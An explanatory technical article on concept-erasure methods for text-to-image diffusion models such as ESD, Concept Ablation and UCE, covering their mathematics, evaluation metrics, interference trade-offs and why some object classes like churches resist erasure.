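# Limits of concept erasure in image generators: dependence on data and object class, speed of removal, and use for real-time moderation

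## What it means to erase a concept from an image generator

Concept erasure is a set of techniques for making an image generator stop producing one chosen thing, such as nudity, a living painter's style, a celebrity's face, or a kind of object. The generators are text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Most early experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from August 2022 whose weights (the learned numbers that determine what it produces) anyone can download. Weight-editing erasure changes those numbers so that the model no longer generates the chosen thing, called the target concept, and ideally still generates everything else.

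*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) applies the word "concept" to objects such as the Eiffel Tower, visual styles, abstractions such as freedom, and violence and nudity. It distinguishes erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, often for reasons of privacy law. Erasure has no such list of examples to work from, since nobody can identify all the pictures that taught a model what nudity looks like. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) formally defines the goal of erasure as ensuring that, when a prompt includes the target concept, the model's output does not belong to the set of images typical of that concept. Because this definition covers only outputs, a model could meet it on every prompt in a test and still hold much of what it had learned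 about the concept in its weights.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise to remove. During training, a program adds a known amount of noise to a picture and the network learns to predict that noise.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation needed to remove noise by working in a compressed space. Stable Diffusion, which grew out of their paper, compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) into a grid of 64 by 64 points with four numbers each (16,384 numbers). A type of network called a U-Net removes noise from the grid in steps that run one after another, and a decoder turns the final grid back into pixels.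 Rombach and colleagues mention 25 to 1,000 steps for earlier models, and the developers of Stable Diffusion tested version 1 with 50. Any safeguard that intervenes at every step therefore adds computation dozens of times per picture.

The prompt comes in through a separate network, the text encoder, which turns each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net then let those vectors influence the image. In each of these layers, every location in the unfinished picture produces a vector of its own, the query (Q). Two blocks of weights, W_K and W_V, turn each word's vector into a key (K) and a value (V). The layer computes

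Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The product QKᵀ measures how well each location's query matches each word's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and each location receives a mix of the words' values in those shares. A word's key therefore affects where it acts in the image, while its value affects what it adds there. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on getting every object in a prompt into the picture, includes maps of these shares for a cat and a bird, and each word's shares are highest over the matching animal. An erasure method can thus change what the words "Van Gogh" add to the image by changing the numbers in W_K and W_V.

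Left to itself this mechanism follows prompts rather loosely, so generators add classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the generator combines them:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + α · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅))

Here z is the noisy compressed picture at the current step, c is the encoded prompt and ∅ is an empty prompt. The term ε(z, ∅) is the network's noise prediction without a prompt, and ε(z, c) is its prediction with the prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt shifts the picture, and the guidance scale α sets how strongly. At α = 0 the prompt has no effect (*Generative Models*, 2026). At 1 the model uses its prompted prediction, and above 1 it goes past that prediction, further from the unprompted one. CompVis, the Munich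 research group behind version 1, sets α to 7.5 in the sample code in its *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*. If the network predicts 0.20 for one of the 16,384 numbers without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the generator uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

One network can make both predictions because its training sometimes omits the caption, 10% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Putting a minus sign in front of the difference moves the picture away from whatever c describes, and several erasure methods use this.

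*EraseAnything++* (2026) describes a general move in image generators from U-Nets to transformers, which also underlie language models and handle text and images as the same kind of sequence. Its example is Flux, which has 12 billion weights. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) notes that Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 have no explicit cross-attention layers, so most erasure methods from the U-Net years do not apply to them directly. These newer models still begin with noise and refine it in steps, but results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are only a starting point for understanding them.

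### Why remove a concept, and where

Image generators acquire unwanted abilities because their developers train them on huge numbers of pictures scraped from the web. Nudity is the most studied case, partly because it can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Likenesses of real people raise the risk of deepfakes. Imitations of artists' styles raise concerns about livelihoods and copyright, and in January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion. The imitations can be close. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which introduced the fine-tuning method ESD, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) asked 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 their confidence that a picture was by a given artist. Real works by the artist averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and real works by a similar human artist 3.16. Whole classes of object, such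 as churches or golf balls, are less often a worry in themselves, but they are convenient for research because standard image classifiers already recognise them.

A developer can intervene at four points. Before training, they can remove unwanted pictures from the data. After training, they can edit the model's weights, either through many small training steps (fine-tuning erasure) or by solving one equation for the new values (a closed-form edit). They can also leave the weights unchanged and use an inference-time method to steer or check each image during generation. Finally, they can filter prompts or finished pictures.

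Users can remove an output filter if they have the model's code and weights. The first Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, but its code was public, and Gandikota and colleagues cite an August 2022 tutorial on removing the filter in five seconds. A company that keeps its model on its own servers does not have this problem. When anyone can download a model, the only protections built into the file are those made by changing the training data or the weights.

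### The retraining of Stable Diffusion 2.0

Filtering the training data seems like the thorough solution, and Stability AI tried it with Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the model from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images, after using a classifier with a cautious threshold to remove suspected pornography.

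Gandikota and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 2 took 150,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). That figure is probably for version 1. CompVis lists 150,000 hours for version 1, while Stability AI's model card for version 2 lists 200,000, though under a heading that still reads "Stable Diffusion v1". Both cards list 256 processors, so either figure amounts to roughly a month of continuous training.

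The month of retraining reduced nudity less than one might expect. Gandikota and colleagues ran both versions on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted the pictures in which the detector NudeNet found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 such pictures, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

The drop from 796 to 417 can't be attributed to filtering alone, because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder. Users complained that celebrities and artists' styles had become harder to generate. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, attributes this to the encoder and denies that the company had removed artists from the data. The filter did cause some damage. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says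 it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and within weeks the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports a similar side effect from filtering sexual and violent images out of the generator's training data. The filters cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and captions containing "man" by 6%. OpenAI then largely corrected this skew by weighting the remaining images differently in training. The filters also discarded about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. OpenAI accepted that loss because it considered teaching a model more later much easier than making it forget.

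Weight editing attempts the harder task of removing a concept from a finished model, because a developer cannot retrain a model for another month each time someone reports a problem after release. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned version 1.4 for 1,000 steps, one example at a time, whereas the base model of version 2.0 was trained for 1.4 million steps on batches of 2,048. On the same I2P prompts, their edited model produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts, fewer than a third as many as the retrained model.

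### How to read the measurements

Researchers can measure the erasure of nudity by counting detections. For objects, they use erased-class accuracy, which is how often a classifier still recognises the erased object in the edited model's images, so lower is better. Gandikota and colleagues tested the erasure of the French horn with 500 pictures generated from the prompt "an image of a French horn". ResNet-50, a standard classifier, recognised a French horn in 99.6% of the pictures before the edit and 0.4% afterwards.

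The same edit also lowered the classifier's accuracy on nine other objects, including golf balls and parachutes, from 75.8% to 49.4%. Such unwanted change in other concepts is called interference. An erasure score means little without a measure of interference, because a model that produced only grey images would get a perfect erasure score. Stronger erasure often brings more interference. When *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared methods on objects, the closed-form edit UCE erased the most but preserved other concepts the least, while ESD erased the least.

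Two further scores measure a model's general performance, usually on everyday scenes from the photo collection MS-COCO. The CLIP score automatically measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. It uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the score to judge captions without human-written references. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.1592 before they erased nudity and 0.1585 after, almost no change. Real photographs scored 0.1561, lower than either, so a higher score does not mean a more realistic image.

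The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is closer to a measure of realism. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. It passes two sets of images through a recognition network, summarises each set by the mean and covariance of the resulting features, and measures the distance between the summaries. Lower scores are better. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.50, the model with nudity erased scored 13.68, and a more strongly edited version scored 17.27. It would be surprising if erasing nudity improved picture quality, and Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the MS-COCO photographs contain no nudity and so resemble the output of a model that cannot draw it. FID scores can also differ between laboratories. For the strongest setting of a rival method, Safe Latent Diffusion, its developers published a score of 18.76, while Gandikota and colleagues got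 25.29, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers.

FID and the CLIP score are averaged over ordinary scenes, so they can stay steady even when the model gets worse at generating a concept close to the erased one. Evaluations such as *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) therefore test unrelated concepts separately. Measures first used on older models are still applied to newer ones. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), for example, uses NudeNet, ResNet-50, FID and the CLIP score on Flux.

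### Three questions, and two meanings of "real-time"

Whether weight editing is useful outside the laboratory depends on three things. The first is how much the result varies with the object and with the data used to edit and test the model. The second is how long one removal takes. The third is whether a live service can use edited weights for moderation when prompts arrive continuously and the list of forbidden concepts keeps changing.

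"Real-time" moderation can refer to two different measures of speed. Added delay is the extra time a safeguard takes for each image generated. Response time is the time from the decision to block a new concept until the block works in the running service. Suppose a service must stop producing a certain person's face from this afternoon. An edit that only replaces existing weights with new values adds no delay, because the amount of computation per image stays the same, but somebody has to compute the edit, test it and load the new weights onto every server before it takes effect. A word filter on prompts could block the person's name within minutes, but it would then add a little delay to every request, including those unrelated to that person.

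## Two ways of editing the weights

Two methods from 2023 show the two basic ways of removing a concept from a trained model. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a fine-tuning method, trains the model to steer away from the target concept when prompted for it. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a closed-form edit, calculates weights that make the cross-attention layers produce chosen outputs for certain words. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau of Northeastern University worked on both. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a point of comparison.

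### ESD: training away from the concept

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a new model in which a picture becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the unwanted concept. In symbols, for a picture x and a concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that x is a picture of c, and η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model would draw two pictures equally often, and the probability that a picture shows a French horn is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. At η = 1, the division makes the second picture nine times as likely as the first.

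Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible picture, but a diffusion model doesn't need them. Its noise prediction works like a slope, showing which way to change a half-finished picture to make it more probable. Taking slopes on both sides of the formula, and using Bayes' rule to rewrite P_old(c | x), leaves only two quantities, both of which the original model can already compute. They are its noise predictions with and without the prompt. The edited model should learn to predict

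ε_target = ε_old(z, ∅) − η · (ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z, ∅))

whenever the prompt is c. As before, z is the unfinished compressed picture and ∅ the empty prompt. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a minus sign in front of the difference. If the original model predicts 0.20 for some number without a prompt and 0.30 with the prompt "French horn", the edited model should learn to predict 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 at η = 1. At η = 3 the goal is −0.10, and at η = 10 it is −0.80.

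Guidance then amplifies the change when the edited model generates an image. Suppose the model has learned its η = 1 goal of 0.10 exactly, and its unprompted prediction is still 0.20. With the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the generator uses 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95. The words "French horn" now push the image away from French horns. At η = 0 they would have no effect, because the goal would be the unprompted prediction.

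All this assumes that the difference between the two predictions contains the concept. To check, Gandikota and colleagues took the difference for several styles and objects, amplified it tenfold and decoded it into pixels. They could see each concept's characteristic patterns in the result.

The training uses two copies of the model, one that stays frozen and one that is edited. At each step, the program picks a random point in the denoising process. The edited copy starts from pure noise and denoises it up to that point with the prompt "French horn", producing a partly denoised picture. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two predictions into ε_target. The edited copy then predicts the noise with the prompt, and the program slightly adjusts that copy's weights to reduce the squared difference between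 its prediction and ε_target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps for each concept, using one picture per step.

The developer supplies a few words and no pictures, since the model generates its own training examples. In both the paper and the published code by Gandikota and colleagues, these examples come from the copy being edited. As that copy gets worse at drawing French horns, its examples presumably show less and less of one, so it may learn less from later steps. The program measures errors only on prompts for the target, so if the edit also changes how the model draws golf balls, the training cannot correct that.

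Another version, for removing a single artwork, does need a picture, because the program adds noise to the real image instead of generating an example. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* this way, his general style and other works the model had memorised changed very little. Erasing several artworks at once started to distort other memorised artworks but had little effect on pictures that were not art.

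### ESD-x and ESD-u

The developer must also decide which weights the training may change. Unlike the cross-attention layers, most of the U-Net's other layers work on the picture itself, including the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other. Gandikota and colleagues illustrate the difference with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the word was in the prompt, while the self-attention layers contributed to both cars.

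ESD therefore comes in two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends mostly on the words in the prompt. ESD-u trains the other layers, except that the published code leaves out the output layer and the layers that encode the current denoising step. Its effect extends to prompts that never name the target.

ESD-x suits artists' styles, because people usually ask for a style by name and other artists may want theirs left intact. In the user study described earlier, participants' average confidence that an imitation was the artist's own work fell from 3.21 to 1.12 out of 5 after ESD-x erased the artist's style. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one artist's style and asked for pictures in another's, the imitations still scored 2.92. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some of his characteristic features from other painters' styles, which made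 it too broad for this purpose.

The breadth of ESD-u is an advantage for erasing nudity, since many prompts in the I2P benchmark produce nudity without mentioning it. On the benchmark's sexual prompts, two automatic detectors together flagged 35% of the original model's pictures as inappropriate. At η = 3, ESD-x reduced this to 23% and ESD-u to 12%. Gandikota and colleagues also used ESD-u to erase whole classes of object.

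Erasing nudity with ESD-u also reduced the share of flagged pictures on other kinds of prompts. On the benchmark's harassment prompts, the share fell from 34% to 16% at η = 1. Some of those pictures may have contained nudity, which one of the two detectors flags. On violence prompts, the share fell only from 43% to 37%.

ESD-x works through the words of the prompt, but it affects more than the exact words used in training. Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", each in a separate model. They then prompted each model for 100 pictures with the name "Eiffel Tower". The original model drew the tower in 79 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They conclude that ESD responds to meaning as well as wording, which seems right, although erasing a synonym removed only about half of the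 towers.

### What a stronger push costs

A larger η pushes the model further from the target concept but also degrades other concepts more. To measure this, Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at three strengths. They then generated 1,000 images of each of ten kinds of object with each edited model and tested whether a classifier still recognised the objects.

| η | Nudity removed | Fall in object accuracy |
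|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 3 removed another 5 percentage points of nudity and doubled the damage to objects. Raising it to 10, the strongest setting, removed only 4 more points and more than doubled the damage again. The ten kinds of object are unrelated to nudity, so all of this damage is interference. It's hard to see why a developer would choose 10 unless removing those 4 points mattered far more than preserving the rest of the model. Even at that setting, 8% of the nudity remained.

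### Concept Ablation: training towards an anchor

Concept Ablation, a second fine-tuning method, specifies what the model should draw instead of the target concept, whereas ESD only gives it something to avoid. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), the developer chooses an anchor concept, usually a broader category that includes the target. The model is then trained to draw an ordinary cat when prompted for Grumpy Cat (a cat famous on the internet), and a generic painting when prompted for a Van Gogh.

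For Grumpy Cat, the authors had ChatGPT write 200 captions containing the word "cat" and used the original model to generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then made a second set of captions with "cat" replaced by "Grumpy Cat". Each training step adds noise to cat pictures and compares the model's noise predictions for the two captions. The prediction for "cat" is held fixed, and the weights are adjusted to move the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" towards it. This takes 100 steps with 8 pictures each, and the standard version changes only the key and value weights, W_K and W_V. Because the target's name contains the word "cat", the authors also continued ordinary training on the cat pictures to stop cats in general from changing.

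Kumari and colleagues first tried the simpler approach of training the model to make larger errors on pictures of the target. With longer training, the model began producing noise, and its pictures of related concepts got worse too. Training towards an anchor avoided this, though pictures in Monet's style still sometimes got worse when they removed Van Gogh's.

### From TIME to UCE: solving for the weights

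A developer can also change W_K and W_V without training. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced a closed-form edit of this kind, called TIME, to change a model's default assumptions, for example so that "a pack of roses" produces blue roses. TIME takes the vector c that the text encoder produces for "roses" in that prompt, and the vector for "roses" in "a pack of blue roses". The two vectors differ because each word's vector also depends on the surrounding words. The new weights should give the plain "roses" the same key and value that the blue "roses" had under the old weights.

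If v* is that desired output, TIME looks for the weights W that minimise

Σ ‖Wc − v*‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors on the words to be changed. The second part penalises any departure from the old weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. TIME changes only the key and value weights in the cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 of these layers, and their key and value weights make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

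TIME's weakness is that its penalty treats all changes to the weights alike, whether or not they affect anything people care about. Orgad and colleagues tested the method with 104 edits, such as turning dogs green. Each edit came with related prompts that should also change ("a puppy") and neighbouring prompts that should not ("a cat"). The edit worked in 88.10% of pictures from the edited prompts and carried over to 69.04% of pictures from the related prompts. The share of pictures from neighbouring prompts that kept their usual appearance fell from 90.13% to 68.34%. A larger λ protects the neighbouring prompts better but weakens the edit. In one example, a model edited to put cows on beaches also put goats there. Raising λ stopped it from putting goats on beaches, but eventually also stopped it from putting cows on beaches in paintings.

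UCE replaces the general penalty with a list. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, let the developer name a set of concepts to change and a second set, the retain set, to keep as they are. Writing c for the vector of a target and p for the vector of a retained concept, UCE minimises

Σ ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W_old p‖²

To erase a target, the developer sets v* to the anchor's output under the old weights. The first sum then measures how far each target's output is from that of its anchor, and the second measures how much each retained concept's output has changed. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same objective to represent a family of closed-form edits, which add a calculated correction to the old weights.

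Both sums consist of squares, so the objective has the shape of a bowl, and at the bottom of a bowl the slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W (Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ) = Σ v*cᵀ + Σ W_old ppᵀ

where ccᵀ is a square table containing the product of every pair of numbers in c. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket on the left gives the new weights:

W = (Σ v*cᵀ + Σ W_old ppᵀ) (Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

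The right-hand bracket records the inputs the developer listed, and the left-hand bracket records the outputs those inputs should have. The program evaluates the formula once for W_K and once for W_V in each layer, and doesn't need to repeat this for different denoising steps because keys and values depend only on the prompt. The inverse depends only on the listed words, so the program can calculate it once and reuse it for every layer.

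The inverse doesn't always exist. A text vector contains hundreds of numbers, and each listed concept fixes the behaviour of W in at most one direction. A short list therefore leaves most directions unconstrained, and infinitely many matrices satisfy the objective equally well. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues solve this by also retaining one artificial vector for each coordinate axis, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. These extra terms keep the weights close to their old values in directions the list doesn't cover. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes this safeguard as an explicit third term in UCE's objective.

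The axis vectors also show how UCE generalises TIME. Suppose a developer retains no real concepts, only the axis vectors, each with weight λ. Their tables add up to λ times the identity matrix I (the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged), and the solution becomes

W = (Σ v*cᵀ + λW_old) (Σ ccᵀ + λI)⁻¹

which is TIME's solution. TIME is thus UCE with an empty retain set. MEMIT, an earlier method for editing facts in language models, is another special case.

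The choice of v* determines what kind of edit UCE makes. To erase the style of the painter Kelly McKernan, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used the output for "art". For "nudity" they used the output for an empty prompt, which makes the word roughly neutral, as ESD would at η = 0. They also reduced bias by shifting the output for "doctor" towards an even mix of genders or ethnic groups. When a name had several word fragments, they matched its last fragment to the last fragment of the anchor.

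Because UCE changes only cross-attention weights, it has the same difficulty as ESD-x with prompts that lead to nudity without mentioning it. On I2P, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues found that UCE reduced nudity by 49%, against 64% for ESD-u. The ESD paper, which shares some of the same authors, reports 83% for ESD-u on the same benchmark. UCE changed ordinary pictures less than either version of ESD. Pictures of everyday scenes made before and after the nudity edits differed by 0.12 for UCE, 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.23 for ESD-u on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look.

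### An example in two dimensions

A toy model with two invented numbers per word is small enough to work through in full. The old weights W_old are the identity matrix, so every word's output equals its vector. The target is "Van Gogh", with the vector (1, 0), and the anchor is "painting", with the vector (0, 1). The developer also puts "painting" in the retain set, since paintings in general should stay as they are.

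The desired output v* for "Van Gogh" is the old output for "painting", (0, 1). Writing each matrix row by row, the ingredients of the formula are:

- v*cᵀ = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]
- W_old ppᵀ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]
- ccᵀ + ppᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

The last matrix is the identity, whose inverse is also the identity, so the new weights are just the sum of the first two:

W = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

Multiplying W by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so "Van Gogh" now has the same output as "painting". Multiplying W by (0, 1) also gives (0, 1), so the output for "painting" has not changed. Both sums in the objective are zero, so the edit is optimal under that objective.

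The edit also changes "Monet", which the developer did not list. In this example, its vector is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number measures its resemblance to Van Gogh and the second its resemblance to paintings in general. Its output was (0.8, 0.6) before the edit and is (0, 1.4) afterwards. The edit has removed everything "Monet" shared with "Van Gogh" and raised the general "painting" component from 0.6 to 1.4.

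The vector for "Monet" is 0.8 times "Van Gogh" plus 0.6 times "painting", and a matrix transforms a weighted sum of vectors into the same weighted sum of their outputs. Any matrix that turns "Van Gogh" into "painting" and leaves "painting" unchanged therefore turns "Monet" into 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 times "painting", however the equation is solved.

TIME's general penalty does little to protect "Monet" here, because it can preserve the neighbour only to the extent that it preserves the target. With λ = 0.1, the value Orgad and colleagues used in their main experiments, "Van Gogh" ends up at about (0.09, 0.91) and "Monet" at (0.07, 1.33), almost the same result as with UCE. With λ = 1, both keep half of their first number, with "Monet" at (0.4, 1.0) and "Van Gogh" at (0.5, 0.5).

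Real models use hundreds of numbers per word, so Monet's vector would also have parts unrelated to any listed concept. UCE leaves those parts alone, so it would change less of the vector than in this example. The outputs also pass through many further layers, so the size of a change in the numbers needn't match the size of the change in the picture. Still, neighbouring concepts are damaged most in practice. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Bui, 2025) measured how well edited models could still draw other concepts. Erasing "garbage truck" damaged "bus", and erasing "nudity" affected "women" and "men" more than "bamboo" or "notebooks".

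Several newer methods start from this problem. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* treats it as a geometric limit on all edits that add a correction to the weights. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes a similar problem in methods that intervene in the guidance or the text vectors. These methods can be too coarse to separate a target from similar-looking concepts. The paper's own method calculates an erasure direction that avoids features important to the retained concepts. Damage can also accumulate over successive edits. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), UCE was among the methods that erased targets most deeply after 100 edits, but its retained concepts had collapsed too.

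### What goes in, and what nobody checks

The methods ask for different things from the developer:

| Method | Developer supplies | Pictures used | Weights changed | Protection for other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Target's name, η | Generated during training | Cross-attention | None |
| ESD-u | Target's name, η | Generated during training | Other layers | None |
| Concept Ablation | Target, anchor, captions | About 1,000, generated beforehand | Usually W_K and W_V | Continued training on the anchor |
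| UCE | Targets, anchors, retain set | None | W_K and W_V | Retain set |

ESD is the easiest to set up because the developer doesn't have to choose an anchor or write a list. UCE needs no pictures or training, but the developer has more to decide. For example, the version in the software library Vision Unlearning has separate settings for how strongly to erase and how strongly to preserve. Bui considers strong dependence on the retain set the main drawback of this kind of edit.

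Neither ESD nor UCE checks whether the concept has disappeared from the model's pictures. ESD stops after 1,000 steps even if the model can still draw the concept, and some objects, such as churches, largely survive. UCE never generates a picture, so even when its objective reaches zero, as it did in the toy example, the developer doesn't know what the edited model draws. To find out, the developer has to generate pictures afterwards and count how many still show the concept.

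Both methods also start from the words the developer provides and don't search for other prompts that produce the same concept, so a user may still be able to produce it with different words. Concept Ablation has the same problem. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, their model could still produce his most famous picture from the prompt "starry night painting". They fixed this by removing that phrase as well, which required someone to notice the problem first.

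Neither paper tests whether someone could restore a removed concept. Gandikota and colleagues write that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", though their project page says only that it is "not easy to circumvent". The more cautious wording is easier to defend because, although an edit cannot be switched off like a filter, anyone who has the weights can train them further. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that such a user could teach their model the removed concept again. They add that even a user without the weights might bring it back by trying many variations of a prompt.

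## Why some object classes are harder to erase than others

After erasure, models still draw some kinds of object much more often than others. With the same settings, one method removed nearly every French horn but only about a quarter of the churches. Some classes may be harder to erase because they go by many names, are broader, or overlap more with similar classes. Each of these reasons accounts for part of the evidence, but none explains why so many churches remained.

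### The ten-class test

The French horn test described earlier was one of ten. Gandikota and colleagues used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from the photo collection ImageNet. They erased a different class from each of ten copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ESD-u at η = 1. The original model and the ten copies then generated 500 pictures of every class, and ResNet-50 assigned each picture one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues later repeated the test with UCE, leaving the retain set empty to see how much an unprotected edit damages other classes.

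The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the right object. The brackets show how far accuracy fell relative to the original model.

| Erased class | Original | ESD-u | UCE | Other nine: original | Other nine: ESD-u | Other nine: UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 (96%) | 0.0 (100%) | 85.1 | 64.5 | 90.3 |
| Chain saw | 66.0 | 6.0 (91%) | 0.0 (100%) | 79.6 | 68.2 | 76.1 |
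| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 (27%) | 8.4 (89%) | 78.7 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Gas pump | 75.4 | 8.6 (89%) | 0.0 (100%) | 78.5 | 66.5 | 80.7 |
| Tench (a fish) | 78.4 | 9.6 (88%) | 0.0 (100%) | 78.2 | 66.6 | 79.3 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 (88%) | 14.8 (83%) | 77.4 | 51.5 | 78.7 |
| English springer (a dog) | 92.5 | 6.2 (93%) | 0.2 (>99%) | 76.6 | 62.6 | 78.9 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 5.8 (94%) | 0.8 (99%) | 76.1 | 65.6 | 79.0 |
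| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 (76%) | 1.4 (99%) | 76.0 | 65.4 | 77.4 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 (>99%) | 0.0 (100%) | 75.8 | 49.4 | 77.0 |
| Average | 78.2 | 12.6 (84%) | 2.6 (97%) | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

ESD-u cut accuracy by about 88% or more for eight of the ten classes. The reduction was 76% for parachute and only 27% for church, so the classifier still detected a church in more than half of that class's pictures. Excluding church would lower the average accuracy after erasure from 12.6% to 7.9%.

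Interference varies just as much. Erasing French horn lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by 26.4 percentage points, and erasing garbage truck lowered it by 25.9. More thorough erasure does not always cause more interference. French horn was the most completely erased class, and church, the least erased, did the least damage. But golf ball lost 94% of its accuracy, and erasing it lowered accuracy on the other classes by only 10.5 points, less than half the drop caused by erasing garbage truck, which lost 88%.

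The result for cassette player is weak evidence because the original model's pictures were classified as cassette players only 15.6% of the time (78 of 500), so there was hardly anything to erase. ImageNet has a separate label for tape players, and the classifier may well have chosen it for many of the other pictures.

How hard a class is to erase depends partly on the method. UCE reduced classification accuracy to zero for five of the erased classes. Church and garbage truck account for nine tenths of the remaining accuracy, summed across classes, and garbage truck is the only class on which UCE did worse than ESD-u. Church was hard to erase with both methods, while parachute was hard mainly with ESD-u.

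UCE also seems to have improved the other classes slightly, which is hard to believe. After the cassette player edit, their accuracy was 5.2 points higher than in the original model. With 4,500 pictures on each side, chance would explain a difference of only one or two points. The original model's figures are identical in the two papers, so the UCE paper probably reuses them, and small differences in how the two teams generated their pictures could account for the rest. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports no similar improvement in its own Imagenette test, where even the best of the earlier methods kept the other classes recognisable in only 55.2% of pictures.

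### Crosses and ribs

Gandikota and colleagues inspected the images and found that ESD sometimes removes only a distinctive part of an object. It removed the crosses from churches and the ribs from parachutes but left the rest of each object.

Some classes may be harder to erase because ESD trains the model away from whatever the target's name adds to its predictions. If a half-finished picture already shows a stone building with a tower, the word "church" may add little except the cross, so the training would mostly remove crosses. This is only a guess. Gandikota and colleagues show examples but don't report how many pictures lost only part of the object.

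The classifier's labels probably exaggerate the differences between classes. The church label covers cathedrals and village chapels, with or without a cross, but ImageNet has more than a hundred separate labels for dog breeds. A model that replaced every English springer with another kind of spaniel would therefore get a perfect erasure score. The drop from 92.5% to 6.2% for English springers doesn't mean that the model stopped drawing dogs, or even spaniels.

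Later research makes the observation more plausible but doesn't settle it. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) argues that relying on text alone weakens methods such as ESD, because there is a gap between how a model represents words and pictures. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) agrees that such edits remain tied to their prompts, and adds that also using reference pictures can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. Such a gap between words and pictures could explain why an edit based on the word "church" misses much of what a church looks like, but not why an edit based on "French horn" misses almost nothing.

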